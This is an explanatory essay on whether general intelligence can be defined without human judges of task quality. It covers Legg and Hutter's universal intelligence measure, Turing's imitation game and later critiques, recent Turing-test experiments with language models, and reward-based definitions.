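# Defining general intelligence without reference to human judgement of task quality

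## What it means to measure intelligence without a judge

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many different kinds of mental task rather than just one. Psychologists took up the idea because people who score well on one sort of test (reasoning, say) tend to score well on others (vocabulary, spatial puzzles), a pattern of correlations Charles Spearman named the "g-factor". Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the term for machines that can handle a wide range of problems. Neither group has settled on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and other AI researchers.

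Many of those definitions mention success, such as solving problems, reaching goals or coping with new situations, but few specify who decides what counts as success. Nobody has to decide whether the answer to a sum is correct, but it seems that somebody has to decide whether a short story is good. This raises the question of whether general intelligence can be defined by success that doesn't depend on an observer's judgement, and what to do with tasks that seem to require such judgement.

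### Agents, environments and tasks

The useful terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program, a rat, or a person pressing keys. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, including whatever produces its reward. The *reward* is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is.

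Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so 1 is the best guess. If the coins are biased, a clever player will notice after a while and switch.

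Rewards can convey a goal to an agent that does not understand instructions. Animal trainers cannot explain a goal to a dog, so they give it food after the right behaviour. But using rewards makes the results somewhat ambiguous, because a low score may mean that the agent could not solve the problem or that it never worked out what the problem was.

A *task* is an environment together with a *success criterion*, a rule that turns what the agent did into a score. In the coin game, the rule is to add up the dollars. A *verdict* is an observer's judgement of how good a performance was, made without a fixed rule, such as a diner's opinion of a meal. Scoring is *judge-free* when a person or machine can apply the rule without anyone's verdict. The agent-environment framework does not by itself make scoring judge-free, because the environment includes whatever produces the reward, and that could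 be a person giving scores.

### A definition is not a test

A definition of intelligence specifies the quantity that a test estimates from a limited sample of behaviour. Legg and Hutter explain the difference with randomness. Roughly, mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random when it has no significant regularity, which means that nobody could compress it much. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a large battery of statistical checks. If passing the battery were the definition of "random", someone could build a sequence with a hidden pattern that passes every check, and it would count as random despite the pattern.

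In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests." A computer with only special routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies could get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. By Boring's definition, it would still be as intelligent as a person with the same score.

A definition of intelligence might need no judges even though every practical test of it uses them. In that case, the objection that people have to mark the essays applies to the tests, not the definition. Conversely, a fully automatic test can estimate something that human verdicts define, as when a program predicts the marks that examiners would give.

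### Why leave the judge out

Much of the motive for measuring intelligence without a judge is to cover more kinds of mind. Legg and Hutter wanted a single notion that covers humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat-bots. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) adds plants and hybrid systems, and José Hernández-Orallo's *The Measure of All Minds* treats living things as particular cases within a wider range of possible minds. Human observers are poorly suited to judging such a range. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who thinks in pictures may underrate them. IQ is also unsuitable, since a modern IQ score only places a person within a group of other people. Even ordinary words may not apply to every kind of mind. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of adding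 more "memory", which makes sense for a computer but not for a human.

Judges also differ from each other. A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell it from a human in typed conversation, so the result depends on who the judges are. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objects that such tests "outsource the task to unreliable human judges" who have no clear definition of intelligence themselves. Psychologists have a similar concern on a smaller scale, because the person who gives an intelligence test can bias it. Legg and Hutter hoped that tests of machines could avoid this problem by automating the examiner.

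A definition of intelligence can also be circular. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the field as the science of "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men". This works as a description of the field but not as a definition of intelligence, because one must already know what intelligence is to know which tasks require it. The only alternative is to ask people which tasks seem to them to require it, which brings back human judgement. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that the human reference is easy to remove by deleting "if done by men", but the remaining phrase, "things that would require intelligence", still leaves intelligence undefined.

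AI researcher Elaine Rich avoided a circular definition by describing AI as the attempt to make computers do what people currently do better. Her description presupposes no notion of intelligence, but the list of tasks shrinks whenever a machine catches up. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) calls the view "inherently anthropocentric and temporally contingent", which seems right. People once regarded remembering long strings of digits and doing quick arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer.

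In November 2007, John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer article for lay readers, asked whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to human intelligence. McCarthy answered "Not yet", because nobody could characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. In *Universal Intelligence*, dated the following month, Legg and Hutter avoided this problem by ignoring procedures. They count an agent as intelligent if it does well in a wide enough range of environments, even if it is a gigantic look-up table inside.

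A definition of intelligence can do without a judge and still be a bad definition. Chen borrows four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. If intelligence were defined as the time it takes to run 100 metres, it could be measured with a stopwatch, but nobody would accept the definition because it has nothing to do with what people meant by the word. So people do have to judge whether a definition fits their concept well enough, and Legg and Hutter themselves say it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one. But that judgement is about how to use a word, which is a separate matter from whether the measurement needs a judge.

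### Legg and Hutter's list

To compare the definitions and tests then on offer, Legg and Hutter drew up a list of desirable properties.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Valid | It captures intelligence, not a related quantity or only a part |
| Informative | It yields a number or a set of numbers, ideally on an absolute scale |
| Wide range | It covers everything from very low to superhuman intelligence |
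| General | It applies to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm |
| Dynamic | It takes direct account of learning and adaptation over time |
| Unbiased | It favours no culture or species |
| Fundamental | It needs no revision as technology and knowledge change |
| Formal | It is precise, ideally mathematical |
| Objective | It "should not appeal to subjective assessments such as the opinions of human judges" |
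| Fully defined | It leaves no part unspecified |
| Universal | It does not centre on humans |
| Practical | A test runs quickly and automatically; a definition can lead to an efficient test |

Only the "Objective" entry excludes verdicts. How much else it excludes is less clear, because human judgement can enter a measurement at three places.

Human judgement enters a test most obviously when someone scores an attempt, such as by giving a story seven out of ten. It also enters when someone writes the success criterion, even if a machine applies it afterwards. For example, a standard puzzle asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The answer key lists 10, and a machine can do the marking. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and then 58. Whoever wrote the key made a judgement, which nearly everyone shares, that the simpler rule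 gives the right answer.

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives a task in English and writes a small program to carry it out. A formula then scores the program by how closely its structure matches that of a reference program. If a person wrote the reference, the automatic score still depends on that person's idea of a good solution, and a program that does the job differently may lose marks. The team knew about this problem and restricted the programming language so that a task would tend to have one obvious solution.

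Finally, somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts towards the total. The Turing Ratio, proposed by Masum, Christensen and Oppacher (2002), would rate AI systems through pairwise contests, much as chess players are rated. Counting wins requires no judge, but Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, call the approach incomplete because it leaves open which tasks to use and how broad, important and relevant each one is. The same argument continues over artificial general intelligence (AGI). IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* observes that people who define AGI as matching humans at most tasks can still debate which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

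### Three senses of "objective"

Part of the difficulty is that "objective" can mean at least three things. A fact is *mind-independent* if it would be true no matter what anyone thought. It is *observer-independent* if every competent observer would reach the same answer about it. A result is *reproducible* if a fixed procedure produces it every time.

Reproducibility, observer-independence and mind-independence are different properties. A ten-pound note is worth ten pounds only because people treat it that way, so its value is not mind-independent, but it is observer-independent because every shopkeeper reads the same value off it. If one editor whose taste never changes marks every submission to a magazine, her marks are reproducible, but they are not observer-independent because another editor would give different marks.

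A quantity can also be mind-independent even if no procedure can determine it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Once someone has fixed the programming language, the answer is a mathematical fact, but no general method can compute it. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, depends on this quantity. It adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, using Kolmogorov complexity to give simpler ones more weight. They accept that no one can calculate the measure exactly, and they defend it as a definition, not as a test.

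Banning the opinions of human judges makes good sense if the aim is observer-independence, but it looks too strong if the aim is reproducibility, because it would also exclude Margaret.

### A theorem, a chess game and a short story

Consider three tasks: proving a stated theorem, winning at chess, and writing a good short story.

A proof of the theorem can be scored entirely without a judge. If the agent writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check that each line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Given the axioms and rules, the proof's validity is about as independent of human opinion as anything can be. But someone has to use judgement earlier, to translate the theorem into the formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone also has to choose the theorem from an endless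 supply of true statements, most of which no one would want to prove.

Chess is a human invention, so checkmate is not mind-independent in quite the way a valid proof is. It is still observer-independent, because anyone who knows the rules will see it. Using wins as a criterion requires choosing an opponent and a time limit, but the main dispute is over how much weight to give them. Everyone in this argument accepts who won the games, but they disagree about what winning shows about intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reworked it. McCarthy quotes the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the *Drosophila* of AI after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy then complains that the field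 behaved as if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to win races.

The short story needs judgement at every stage. A program could count the words, check the spelling and penalise clichés from a list, but a dull story can pass all these checks, so in practice a reader has to decide whether it is any good. People also disagree about whether the task belongs in a measure of intelligence. The psychologist Howard Gardner, in a definition that Legg and Hutter collected, takes intelligence to include the ability to create products "valued within one or more cultural settings". On that view, intelligence depends partly on what people value, and storytelling plainly belongs. Legg and Hutter count creativity only so far as it has a measurable effect on performance in some well-defined environment. A story that moves its readers then counts only if some environment rewards it, and either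 a rule or a reader has to supply that reward.

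## The view that intelligence is what observers recognise

Readers can often tell that a story is good without being able to say what rule they used. Perhaps intelligence is similar, and an intelligent thing is one that suitable observers take to be intelligent. Alan Turing came close to this view in the last part of his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Someone who can predict what a machine will do feels little temptation to call it intelligent, so two people can disagree about the same machine because one of them has worked out its rules.

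### From a chess game to a jury

Turing followed the remark with a small experiment. A rather poor chess player plays against an ordinary human opponent and against a "paper machine", a person who acts as a computer by following written rules with pencil and paper. The player tries to tell which is which. Turing had tried something like this himself, and reported that the player may find it quite hard.

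*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) extended the game to almost any topic of conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants, a human and a machine, who both try to pass as the human. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the contestants correctly after five minutes.

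Two years later Turing described a different version on BBC radio, in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury questions the contestants one at a time, and a machine passes if it deceives a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, who must not be experts about machines. The machine may use tricks such as pausing before answering or making spelling mistakes. Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing said at least 100 years.

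Jack Copeland, who edited the collection of Turing's papers that includes the broadcast, thinks the jury version is worse than the version with two contestants. Jurors determined not to be fooled can call everybody a machine, but an interrogator who knows that exactly one of two contestants is human can't. At a contest at Dartmouth College in 2000, judges who met the contestants one at a time mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human.

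### Intelligence and colour

In *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2022) argues that Turing treated the interrogator's response as part of what intelligence is. Turing is usually read as a behaviourist, for whom a machine that behaves as if it thinks does think, and the game checks its behaviour. Proudfoot argues that this reading doesn't explain the game's design. If Turing had only wanted to measure the machine's behaviour, he could have given it a set of problems. Instead he added a human rival, hid both contestants, required the machine to deceive, and recorded how the interrogator responded.

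Philosophers call such a property *response-dependent*. Having the property consists, at least in part, in producing a certain response in certain observers under certain conditions. Colour is the standard example. On a response-dependent theory, a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. The tomato may look black under a blue lamp, and a colour-blind person may take it for brown, but it is still red. Individual observers can therefore be wrong about its colour, even though red would not exist without observers.

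In Proudfoot's version for machines, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on topic. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the game.

Other scholars dispute that Turing meant this. Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning people against prejudice when he called intelligence an emotional concept. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that a concept which depends on people's reactions is "mathematically empty" and that an engineer could learn nothing from it about how to build an intelligent machine. Proudfoot replies that engineers also need to know when they have succeeded. That seems right, since a thermometer is useful even though nobody can learn from it how to build a stove. In *Deceptive Appearances*, Wheeler (2020) argues that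 Proudfoot's analysis falls short. Proudfoot reports that one of Wheeler's objections is that the analysis assumes one particular version of response-dependence. The view may be worth holding even if Turing didn't hold it.

A response-dependent property depends on minds, but it might not vary between observers if all competent observers respond in the same way. Proudfoot accepts that Turing's criterion is subjective in the sense of depending on minds, but argues that it can be objective in the sense of being free from personal bias. Hiding the machine prevents its looks from counting against it. Interrogators who tend to see minds everywhere will be equally generous to the machine and the human, so their generosity should cancel out. Majority opinion does not decide the matter either, and Turing called it absurd to find out whether machines can think by taking a Gallup poll.

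### What an observer can do without a rule

The best reason to use observers is that they can recognise competence that nobody can write a rule for. Turing imagined an interrogator asking a contestant whether "a spring day" would do as well in a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The contestant says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests a winter's day, which does scan, and the contestant replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Anyone who reads poetry can see that the second answer takes more than a knowledge of metre. An interrogator can base each question on the previous answer, so nobody has to list every possible follow-up in advance, as they would when writing a marking scheme.

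The same freedom means that nobody has to list the tasks beforehand. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, count this as an advantage over the fixed benchmarks that AI researchers mostly use. A model may have memorised the answers to a benchmark, but an interrogator who notices a weakness can keep testing it.

Observers also don't need a theory of intelligence before they start. In the broadcast, Turing said he saw no need to agree on a definition of thinking, only to separate the properties of a brain that matter from those that don't, such as having the consistency of cold porridge. He suggested calling the machines that passed "Grade A", to avoid begging the question of whether they think.

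People sorted things by colour long before anyone knew about wavelengths, and the later science had to explain how they did it. A theory of intelligence likewise has to fit at least some of the cases that people already recognise. But this is a better reason to start with observers' judgements than to keep them in the definition, because science can later correct those judgements, as zoologists corrected the common view that whales were fish.

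Turing's remark about predictability also shows a difference between intelligence and colour. A physicist who knows exactly how a tomato reflects light still sees it as red, but by Turing's account, someone who knows exactly how a machine works stops seeing it as intelligent. In 1952 he said one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". Copeland notes that Marvin Minsky later compared intelligence to the unexplored regions of Africa, which disappear as soon as someone explores them. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

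If an observer's response determines whether a machine is intelligent, a machine could stop being intelligent when somebody publishes a good explanation of how it works, even though the machine has not changed. Turing's rule against expert jurors avoids this problem by excluding people who would know the explanation. But it is strange for a definition to depend on excluding the people who know most about what is being judged.

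### The judge who met too much Shakespeare

Hugh Loebner, a businessman, started an annual contest based on Turing's test in 1991. In the first, a few judges mistook programs for people. One judge also mistook a woman for a program, because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The computer scientist Stuart Shieber concluded in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Legg and Hutter cite the Shakespeare case as an example of the test's unreliability.

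A defender of response-dependence can accept the case and keep the theory, because one judge with low expectations of human beings doesn't refute it, just as one colour-blind person doesn't refute a theory of red. Turing asked for average interrogators, and on the radio he wanted each jury to judge "quite a number of times". However, this defence requires a group of normal judges whose responses largely agree. Nearly everyone with ordinary eyesight agrees that tomatoes are red, but it isn't obvious that there is a similar group for intelligence. If scholars of Elizabethan drama would have recognised the woman as human and most other people wouldn't, average interrogators would be worse judges than the scholars.

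### Intelligent or merely human

Many critics have thought the Turing test measures how human something is. Legg and Hutter point out that, to pass, a machine has to hide its ability to do fast arithmetic and may have to fake typing errors, neither of which has anything to do with intelligence.

Robert French developed this objection in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), using associative priming. People recognise a word such as "butter" faster if they have just seen a related one such as "bread". French imagined an interrogator who measures these recognition times on a sample of people the day before the test, and then picks as human the contestant whose times are closer to theirs. He argued that a machine would always fail, because the strengths of the associations come from a lifetime of human experience and cannot be worked out without having lived it.

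Copeland replies that this breaks the rules, because the interrogator may only ask questions and may not bring equipment to measure reaction times. He adds that Turing's reasons for excluding experts on machines also apply to experts on minds. These replies rule out measuring reaction times but don't answer the underlying objection, because French also had questions that need no equipment, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. An ordinary juror could ask that, and an intelligent creature that had never seen a cereal packet could easily answer in a way that showed it wasn't human.

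A better reply is that the test was meant only as a sufficient condition. Passing shows intelligence, but failing doesn't show a lack of it, so it doesn't matter that a brilliant Martian would fail. But a sufficient condition isn't a definition. We can't use it to determine whether a dog is more intelligent than a fly, or what the Martian and a person who passes have in common. If we turn it into a definition by making the condition "if and only if", the Martian counts as unintelligent because it isn't human enough.

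### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block made the opposite objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), arguing that something could pass the test without being intelligent. He was criticising an improved version of Turing's idea that defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

1. A conversation of fixed length, say an hour, can only take a finite number of forms, because people can only type so much in an hour.
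2. In principle, a team of programmers could go through all of these conversations and keep every one in which one party's replies are sensible throughout.
3. A machine could store the conversations they kept. Whenever the judge typed something, it would find a stored conversation that began in the same way and print the next line.
4. This machine would reply sensibly to whatever the judge said, so by the definition it would be intelligent.
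5. But the machine only looks things up, and the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

The table would be enormous. If a judge had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each of ten turns, there would be 10³⁰ sequences to prepare for. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because a definition should be correct for possible cases as well as actual ones.

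Block's improved definition depends heavily on the word "sensible". Shieber keeps the word when he discusses the argument, but warns readers not to take it too literally. A reply can be sensible and still so stilted that it gives the machine away. If a judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense", which is Block's example, the right reply is nonsense. "Sensible" therefore means something like "what a person might well say at this point", and people have to decide what that is. The programmers decide when they fill the table, and the judge decides again during the conversation. Block's definition replaces a judgement about whether the contestant is human with a long series of judgements about its replies.

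Proudfoot answers by including the words "in the actual world" in the criterion, so that merely possible machines can't count against it. Newman had made a similar point about chess on the radio, when he said that a program that analysed every possible variation would take the Manchester computer thousands of millions of years. Proudfoot's restriction protects the criterion from counterexamples, but it doesn't explain why the table isn't intelligent, since the table would meet the criterion if someone did find room for it.

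Legg and Hutter accept that conclusion, since only performance matters under their definition. They also point out that Block's attack applies to any test that measures only external behaviour, which includes most intelligence tests. The lookup table is therefore no reason to prefer scoring without human judges, since a table could hold the answers to mathematical problems as easily as replies to small talk. People who think the table is unintelligent need to look at how a system produces its answers, whether or not a human scores them.

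### Real judges in 2025

Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-party game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games, and the median conversation had eight messages.

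They tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They ran GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both with minimal instructions and with the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human.

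| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, meaning that interrogators can't reliably pick out the human. Both models passed in both groups of participants when given the persona. ELIZA's low score is evidence that the interrogators weren't all guessing. But Turing in effect predicted that a machine would fool an average interrogator 30 per cent of the time, and ELIZA fell only three percentage points short of that among the Prolific participants.

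Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, but they would choose a perfect copy of a human only half the time. They were therefore detecting a real difference between the model and the people, but they mistook it for a sign of being human because the model fitted their idea of a human better than the actual humans did.

The interrogators' strategies help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. One of the more accurate reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is fundamentally one of "humanlikeness" and not a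 direct test of intelligence.

They argue that the models didn't win by superficial tricks, because each model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is a fair defence of the result as a measure of imitation, but it doesn't support Proudfoot's criterion, which requires a machine to *appear intelligent* to the interrogator. The interrogators judged only who seemed human, and when ignorance is taken as evidence of being human, a machine can seem more human by seeming less intelligent.

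The two groups also gave different results. LLaMa with the persona won 65 per cent of its games on Prolific and 45 per cent among the undergraduates. Differences between the judges may not fully explain this, since the human witnesses came from the same two groups, the instructions to the models differed slightly, and the undergraduates could ask about campus lunch spots. But a response-dependent definition needs normal observers, and it isn't obvious that either group qualifies.

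### Judges that are not human

A newer proposal keeps the observer and drops the requirement that the observer be a person. Dan Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, a post of 30 March on the blog of the Poggio Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces the idea to a conversation with the computer scientist Santosh Vempala. Let A and B be any two types of agent, such as two AI models. One copy of B acts as the judge. It has a conversation with a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or an A pretending to be B, and then guesses which it was. Mitropolsky defines A as at least as intelligent as B, written A ≥ B, if

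P(B guesses correctly) ≤ ½ + ε,

where ε is a small allowance that he leaves open. A is strictly more intelligent if A can pass as B but B can't pass as A. The thought is that an agent which can do a perfect imitation of B can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can tell.

The judges therefore don't have to be human. If B is a human and A is a program, the setup is close to Turing's jury test, but two programs can be compared with no people in the conversation. A computer can count the correct guesses, because whoever sets up the experiment knows which partner was which.

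This relation gives a ranking only if it is *transitive*, meaning that if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. Mitropolsky proves transitivity only for a special class of agents, in a modified game where the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself. The judge B sometimes asks its partner to imitate C. A's imitation of C must look the same to B as B's own, or B could tell A from itself. The two imitations must also look the same to C, or B could ask its fresh copy to play C, show it the conversation, and notice the different reaction. So A passes as C, because B does. The proof assumes that an agent's imitation doesn't depend on what came earlier in the conversation, and that a "basically competent" agent will try these moves.

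The definition, like the proof, depends on the judge's competence. A brilliant program that always guessed "another copy of me" would be right half the time, so every agent, including ELIZA, would count as at least as intelligent as that program. To rule this out, the definition must specify what makes a judge competent, which is uncomfortably close to specifying what makes a judge intelligent.

Mitropolsky also says that any two agents are comparable, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. If one program speaks only French and another only Finnish, neither can pass as the other, so the definition doesn't rank one above the other or make them equal.

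French's objection applies here too, except that the test favours the judge's own type rather than humans. If B has memorised an odd string of characters from its training data, it can ask for the string, and a far more capable A that has never seen it will fail. Mitropolsky suggests letting A question a separate copy of B before the game begins, which would help if A knew what to ask. In March 2026 he was still working on experiments with leading AI models, and he acknowledged that they might all score around 50 per cent against one another.

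## The view that intelligence is success in a wide range of environments

A definition of intelligence that relies on an observer has to specify what makes the observer competent. Legg and Hutter avoid this by measuring how much reward an agent collects. They started with ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and looked for common features. The definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, and they tie intelligence to how well this goes. Many also mention learning or new situations, which implies that the individual can't know everything about its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into the definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

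To turn the sentence into mathematics, they had to decide what a goal is, how to score success, which environments to include and how much each should count.

### Putting the goal in the reward

In this framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r*, the agent replies with an action *a*, and the cycle repeats. This produces a history:

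o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

An agent is any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. An environment is any rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. Neither definition restricts how the rule works internally, so an agent could be a program that ignores its observations and outputs the digits of some number.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, considered three ways of giving such an agent a goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would be limited to one goal. Someone could explain the goal in words, but this works only for agents that understand language. They chose instead to convey the goal through the reward, so every agent has the same goal of collecting as much reward as possible. This fixed goal isn't very restrictive, because an environment can give reward for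 anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

In Legg and Hutter's model, reward comes from the environment, whereas the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person who touches it. They agree that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that converts the state of the environment into reward, but they fold this system into the environment for simplicity. They can't give the agent control over it, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

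The two-coins game shows how the framework produces a score without a judge. The player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 wins half the rounds on average, one who always guesses 0 wins a quarter, and one who guesses at random wins a third. Somebody had to design the game and decide that a correct guess earns a dollar, but scoring the guesses after that requires no human judgement of their quality.

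### Adding up reward over time

Average reward per round doesn't settle which agent is better when agents learn at different speeds, because the ranking can depend on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first has a total of about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

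The usual solution in reinforcement learning is to discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *i* steps away by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. However long this horizon is, some tasks need a longer one. Somebody would also have to choose γ, and different choices could rank the agents differently.

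Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then the total reward it can expect to collect there:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The coin game breaks this rule, because it can pay a dollar a round forever. It would fit if it paid 1/2 for a win in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always guessing 1 would then have a value of 0.5. This version offers little reward for learning, since half the money is at stake in the first round. The definition also includes versions that pay out more slowly. Each environment has its own balance between early and late reward, so nobody has to choose γ. The overall balance depends on how much weight each environment gets.

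### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer program can describe. This excludes many possible environments whose rules have no finite description, and no computer could run a test in those. It includes environments with chance in them, because a program can specify the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. The restriction seems mild, since they know of no law in standard physics that a computer couldn't in principle simulate.

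Infinitely many environments remain, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent in an unfamiliar environment can explain what it has seen in many ways. If simple environments count for more, agents that favour simple explanations will score better overall.

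One of their examples shows why intelligence should not be judged by success in a single environment. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes. But in the thirteenth round, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The dim player does better in this game, but games with shorter descriptions get more weight, and a game in which yes always wins the note has a shorter description than one with an exception in round thirteen. The sensible player should therefore come out ahead overall.

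An environment's simplicity depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The exact length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

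Legg and Hutter give each environment a weight of 2 to the power of −K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing a given program of K(μ) bits by tossing a coin for each bit. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, all methods do equally well on average if every problem counts the same. The theorem doesn't apply here because the weights are unequal.

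Legg and Hutter's "Universal Intelligence" weights environments by complexity, which isn't the same as difficulty. An environment with elaborate rules would be complex but trivially easy if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(π), is the weighted sum of its values in all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two agents.

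| Complexity | Weight | Value for A | A's value × weight | Value for B | B's value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | 0.278 | | 0.253 |

A has the higher total, although B does better in two of the three environments and has a much higher unweighted average (0.73 against 0.47). B's excellent performance in the most complex environment barely raises its total, because even a perfect score there would add only 1/32, or about 0.03.

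### How different agents compare

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the most obvious pattern. A basic learner keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation, and usually picks the action with the best record. It should beat the random agent in almost every environment. But it can't learn to alternate between "up" and "down" in an environment that rewards doing so, because it doesn't relate one action to the last. An agent that remembers two steps back can learn this pattern.

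An agent that considers only the next reward has trouble with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward in each round. Climbing earns nothing at first, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns more than five times what resting through both rounds would have earned. The agent will mostly stay at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. Each extra ability raises the score, as one would expect.

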